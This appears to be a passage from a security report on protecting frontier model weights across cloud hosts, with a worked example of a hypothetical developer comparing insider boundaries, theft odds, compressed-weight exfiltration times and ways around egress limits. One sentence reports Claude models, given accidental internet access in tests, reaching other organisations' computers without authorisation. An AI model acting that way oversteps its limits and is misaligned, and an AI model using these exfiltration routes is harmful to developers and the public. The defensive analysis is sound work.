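Nothing in the public record shows that AWS deleted its copies of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June, or that Anthropic asked it to. Anthropic described the order as being about access, and both companies expected or hoped to bring the models back.

Classmethod's test shows that an error message doesn't prove a model has been unloaded. On the same day that Fable 5 worked through Bedrock's older endpoint, the newer one returned a "does not exist" error in all five regions the tester tried, although AWS says the two endpoints run on the same inference engine. Similarly, Willison's error on 12 June shows that Anthropic's API had stopped accepting his requests, but the weights may still have been in the accelerators' memory.

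The quick return doesn't show whether AWS kept the weights either. A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, so AWS could have deleted everything and received a fresh copy overnight, though it more likely kept the files. AWS listed Fable 5 in two regions before the withdrawal, and Classmethod found it in five on 1 July. A listing doesn't prove that a region holds the weights, but AWS was evidently preparing the model for wider release while nobody could use it.

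The order's phrase "any foreign national" would also seem to include Amazon's foreign engineers. Switching off the service for customers does not block access for an engineer who can reach a stored copy. Neither company's notice mentions these engineers.

Anthropic's 30-day rule allowed a prompt sent on 10 June to be kept until 10 July, well after the model had been withdrawn and restored. The account setting for data sharing also stayed on, so InfoQ advised customers who had turned it on during those three days to turn it off.

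### What to secure before release

A developer has the most leverage before it delivers the weights. Four arrangements are worth having in place by then.

1. **Control of filter versions.** The safest design makes the filters part of the software that attestation measures, so that a machine with an outdated filter never gets the key to the weights. At the least, the host should report which version is running in each region. The developer can check this by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending a fixed set of harmless prompts that the current filter blocks. If one region answers them, it has an old filter or none. This test won't catch a host that loosens the filter for one favoured customer.

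2. **Logs.** Besides the record of weight loads that its contract should already secure, the developer needs daily counts of blocked requests and a description of any misuse the host finds. The usual failure is silence, which looks the same as a quiet week. A developer can tell them apart by planting a test: spread a recognisable but harmless pattern over several accounts and see whether the host reports it, and how soon. A missing daily log should set off an alarm on its own.

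3. **A tested way to stop the service.** The host should name someone who can act at any hour, since orders may arrive on a Friday evening, and agree how that person will know the request is genuine. It should be possible to stop one customer, one region or one model, because Anthropic had to cut off everyone to exclude some. Before release, the two companies should run a drill with a script like Willison's pointed at every endpoint in every region, and time it from the request to the last successful answer. A failed shutdown is easy to miss, because customers complain when a model stops and not when it carries on.

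4. **Confirmation of deletion.** This starts at delivery, with a list of every account and region that receives a copy. When the model is withdrawn, the host should go through the list, restart the machines that had the weights in memory, and only then sign the deletion certificate that the contract should require. The developer should destroy its wrapping key, if it kept one. A request for that key after the certified date would be a clear sign that somebody still has the encrypted files and is trying to load them. If the host encrypted its copy with its own key, or kept a readable one, there would be no request to see. The developer might then learn of the failure only when the model turned up somewhere else.

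## A worked comparison of one model under different hosts

Larch is a hypothetical AI developer with one frontier model. It can serve the model from its own data center, through a service it runs on rented machines, or through a service run by a cloud provider. It can also do all of these at once, across three clouds. Anthropic sells Claude in roughly this way, but without the first option.

### The assumptions

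All of Larch's numbers are made up. A real developer would replace them with answers from its own staff and its hosts.

- The weights take up 1 TB (assumed). RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, so this is at the small end.
- A server has eight accelerators with 200 GB of memory each (assumed), so one server can hold the whole model.
- At Larch, 60 people (assumed) could reach the weights or change the rules that protect them, wherever the service runs.
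- Larch's own building adds 40 people (assumed), mostly technicians, guards and repair staff.
- Cloud 1, where Larch runs its own service on rented machines, adds 700 people (assumed).
- Clouds 2 and 3 run the service themselves and add 1,100 people each (assumed), because their staff also build and operate the serving software.

The controls described here are also assumptions. Every host encrypts the stored files and requires two people to release new software. The clouds give their staff no login to the machines, as AWS describes for Nitro, and require two people to change a key rule. At Larch, a key administrator can change a rule alone. In all of the buildings, a technician can work alone on a running server, and none of the accelerators uses confidential computing.

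In the table, "inside" means that one person in the role could get a readable copy, or could change whatever prevents that or order it changed. "Individuals shut out" means that no one person could do either, but several together could. "Shut out" means that people in the role could do neither, even together.

| Role | Own building | Developer-run on cloud 1 | Cloud-run on cloud 2 or 3 | All at once |
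|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building staff | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Host's administrators | Shut out; no outside host | Individuals shut out | Individuals shut out | Individuals shut out |
| Software signers | Individuals shut out | Individuals shut out | Individuals shut out | Individuals shut out |
| Key administrators for the serving copy | Inside | Inside | Individuals shut out | Inside |
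| Developer's staff | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Host's executives | Shut out; no outside host | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Total people (assumed) | 100 | 760 | 1,160 | 3,000 |

Larch's own building has by far the shortest list, but clouds 2 and 3 handle keys better. Larch could fix that by requiring a second approval for key changes, which would be much cheaper than changing hosts.

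### Another host can only enlarge the boundary

The last column takes the least secure entry in each row, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose where to get it. If B₁ is the group of people who could reach the weights in Larch's building, and B₂, B₃ and B₄ are the groups for the three clouds, the total boundary is their union:

B = B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ∪ B₄

The union contains everyone who is in at least one group. Adding up the four groups gives 100 + 760 + 1,160 + 1,160 = 3,180, but this counts Larch's 60 people four times. Counting them once leaves 3,000.

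B contains each group in full, so adding a host can't remove anybody from B. The rule doesn't cover replacing one host with another, because the people at the old host leave B once that host has deleted its copies.

The same rule applies to buildings within one cloud, so a developer can shrink the boundary by limiting where a host serves the model. Claude Mythos Preview launched in April 2026 for a restricted group of customers. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists it in a single region, Northern Virginia, and on one of Bedrock's two endpoints, and AWS doesn't forward requests to other regions. AWS doesn't give a reason, though it may have been short of capacity. Technicians in its other regions have no machines serving the model to attack, but AWS could still store copies of the weights elsewhere.

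### What the head count is worth

Suppose each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year (assumed) of stealing the weights successfully, independently of everyone else. With *n* people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This gives about 0.1% a year for the 100 people in Larch's own building, 0.8% for the developer-run service on cloud 1, 1.2% for a cloud-run service, and 3% for all 3,000 people. Over ten years, the 0.1% grows to about 1% and the 3% to about 26%.

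Nobody knows the real chance per person, so the comparison between arrangements is more useful than any single percentage. It is also doubtful that the chances are independent, because one event can tempt or pressure many people at once. For example, a foreign agency might start a recruiting campaign, an executive might give an order, or a newly discovered flaw might make theft easy for everyone on a team.

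For example, assume all the danger falls in one year out of 20, when each person's chance is 20 times higher. The average chance per person is unchanged. The average yearly chance of at least one theft among the 3,000 people falls from 3% to about 2.3%, because several thefts would tend to happen in the same year. But in the bad year the chance is about 45%, and a developer that planned for a steady 3% would be badly unprepared.

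Independence matters even more when a theft takes two people. Among 3,000 people there are about 4.5 million pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are thieves is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent. The yearly risk is then about 0.045%. But a thief who needs an accomplice will look for one. If we assume the search succeeds one time in ten, the risk is 0.3%, still a tenth of the risk when people can act alone.

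### How long a copy takes

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time to copy it is 8 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. The last column is for the same file after an attacker has compressed it.

| Outbound speed | 1 TB (assumed size) | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days |

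The factor of 16 comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A company compressing a model for its own use needs the small version to work well immediately, but a thief can restore the lost quality later with more training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to about 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount in its original training data. The retrained model scored only 1.6% lower than the original on a standard test of general knowledge.

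That model was tiny compared with frontier models. Some evidence suggests that larger models compress even better, but it comes from comparing the compressed numbers with the originals, not from testing the repaired model. Developers also often compress models before serving them, which leaves a thief less to gain from further compression. The last column is therefore a reasonable worst case for planning, not a prediction.

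A slow copy succeeds only if nobody notices it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With an assumed *p* of 1%, a 93-day copy succeeds about 39% of the time and a 5.8-day copy about 94% of the time. The serving weights don't change, so pieces copied on day 1 and day 90 still fit together.

### Limiting what can leave

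Egress controls limit outbound bandwidth. The principle behind them, set out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), is that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used.

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It regarded them as more experimental than its other new controls, most of which followed established practice elsewhere. Unusual outbound traffic is meant to trigger a block, and Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until they work even against a thief who has broken into much of the system. It also said it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits forced its staff to work out where data was leaving and why.

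The limits have to leave room for customer traffic. If a token is four bytes and each customer receives 50 tokens a second (both assumed), one customer uses 1,600 bits a second. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would allow only 625 customers at a time. A popular service might need 100 Mbit/s, enough for 62,500 customers, and at that speed an uncompressed copy of Larch's model takes 22 hours to transfer. Compressing the answers would allow a lower limit, because text compresses much better than weights do.

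A thief can also hide data inside ordinary answers to customer accounts they control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests allowing a message out only if it matches an incoming request. That rule stops a machine from sending data unprompted, but a thief can still send requests, so the developer also has to check who its customers are.

The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving through all exits. If Larch instead limits each of 100 servers to 1 Mbit/s (assumed), a thief who controls all of them can send a different piece of the model from each and finish in 22 hours, compared with 93 days through one server.

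Who can set the limit depends on who controls the network:

- In its own building, Larch can install equipment that physically can't send data any faster.
- On cloud 1, Larch can write network rules in its own account. But an administrator of that account could relax them, and the host controls the network underneath.
- On clouds 2 and 3, only the host can set a limit. Larch can ask for one in the contract, along with the traffic records.

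Anthropic's published list of the controls it requires from partners doesn't include outbound limits. The list isn't exhaustive, so the private contracts may still require them.

Developers take a risk when they depend on another company's network settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a misconfigured environment at a third party gave Claude models internet access during security tests, which led to unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The weights did not leak, but Anthropic had relied on a setting that another company controlled.

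Outbound limits also don't stop someone from removing hardware, since a 1 TB drive fits in a pocket. Brown and colleagues left such people out of their model for this reason.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* makes the same point. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for hardware to enforce the outbound limit, and for each group of machines with access to the weights to be kept inside a single building. When staff need to move more data than the limit allows, they carry it on encrypted drives. A company that permits this needs good records of every drive, because a thief's drive would look much the same.

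### Four attackers

Suppose a dishonest technician is working alone at night in any of the four arrangements. Encryption protects against the simplest theft, which is taking a disk. Stealing an accelerator doesn't work either, because its memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The technician's best option is to attach equipment to a running server and read the weights as they move between chips. The weights mostly move when the service starts, so the technician would have to wait for a restart or cause one.

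Nothing in the assumed set-up reliably stops that, though doing it takes considerable skill. The set-up lacks a rule that nobody works on these servers alone. Thiergart and colleagues require two cleared people to be present at all times, and a continuous escort for everybody else, including suppliers' repair staff. Larch can impose a similar rule in its own building, but has to negotiate it with each cloud provider.

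A thief who steals the login of Larch's key administrator can change the rule, decrypt the stored files and download them, perhaps within 13 minutes. Requiring a second approval for key changes would stop this. An outbound limit would slow the download, but only if the stolen login can't also raise the limit.

The same thief can do much less with a login stolen from one of the clouds, because the host's administrators can't read customers' memory and can't change key rules alone. Under these assumptions, a large host limits the damage from a stolen login better than Larch does. But the thief can still target Larch's administrator, whichever arrangement Larch chooses.

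**A team sent by the host's executives** is a threat only on the clouds, since Larch's own building has no outside host. Most of the technical controls fail against this team. Two-person review doesn't help if both reviewers are following orders, the host runs the network that enforces the outbound limit, and it can bypass its own key service. A cloud-run service is the easiest target, because the host already writes and operates the program that holds the readable weights.

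Only the contract and the difficulty of keeping a secret remain. If ten people have to take part and each has a 20% chance of reporting it (both figures are assumed), the chance that all ten stay quiet is about 11%. That calculation treats their decisions as independent, which is doubtful here too, since people who see their colleagues going along are less likely to object.

Larch could also put a different forensic watermark in each host's copy of the weights. These are hidden marks that let an owner trace a stolen model, and Brown and colleagues found in tests that they required few resources and were reasonably robust. If a copy leaked, Larch could tell which host it came from. The marks wouldn't stop the theft, but an executive who knew about them would have more reason to fear being caught.

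Thiergart and colleagues describe the strongest attackers as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A state agency with those resources could bribe a technician, steal logins, plant an employee or, in some countries, order the host to cooperate. None of Larch's four arrangements would stop it, but two-person rules and outbound limits would slow it down and make it more likely to be caught.

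The draft standard doesn't offer Larch a way to sell its model safely either. The protected network it describes has no outside connections, so a model inside it can't answer customers over the internet. The network is mainly meant to protect models that companies use for their own research, and even for that use, the drafters doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Anthropic is planning "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it doesn't have such security today.

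### The case for a large cloud

A boundary of 100 people at a young company may be easier to get past than one of 760 people, most of them at a large cloud, even though the smallest boundary has looked best so far. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked in security or closely related roles. If Larch has 800 employees (assumed) and matches that share, it has about 42 security staff. Keeping one post occupied around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so ten such posts would use up the whole team and leave nobody to test the software, investigate alarms or vet new employees.

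This report has no comparable figures for security staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but each company has built its own servers, key hardware and login systems, which Larch can't afford to do. Their size doesn't guarantee security, as the 2023 theft of government email from Microsoft showed.

Cloud 1 adds 700 insiders where Larch's own building adds 40, so each of the cloud's people would have to be 17.5 times less likely to succeed for the insider risk to be equal. Better vetting, cameras and restricted commands might achieve that.

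The risk from outside hackers is probably the stronger argument for the cloud. If they have an assumed 2% chance a year of getting the weights from Larch's own building and 0.5% from cloud 1, adding the insider risk brings the totals to about 2.1% and 1.3%, even though the cloud's boundary includes more than seven times as many people.

This works only if Larch also moves its training and storage to the cloud, or protects the original files as carefully as the cloud does. If it keeps the originals in a poorly guarded office, hackers will target that office, and renting from the cloud will have added 700 people without improving security.

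The choice then depends on which attacker worries Larch most:

- If it is hackers or careless staff, Larch should probably run its own service on one large cloud, close its own building, and require two people to change any key rule.
- If it is the host's management, perhaps because the host sells a competing model, Larch needs its own building and enough people to guard it. Until it can afford them, it could choose a host that doesn't develop models.
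- If Larch needs the sales that a cloud-run service brings, it can limit the damage by giving the clouds a less dangerous model and keeping its most capable one in a single place.

Larch's salespeople will want all three clouds. In this example, going from only the developer-run service on cloud 1 to all the arrangements at once expands the trust boundary from 760 people to 3,000. The extra revenue has to justify that increase, and Larch should also consider the harm to people outside the company if the model could help somebody build a weapon.
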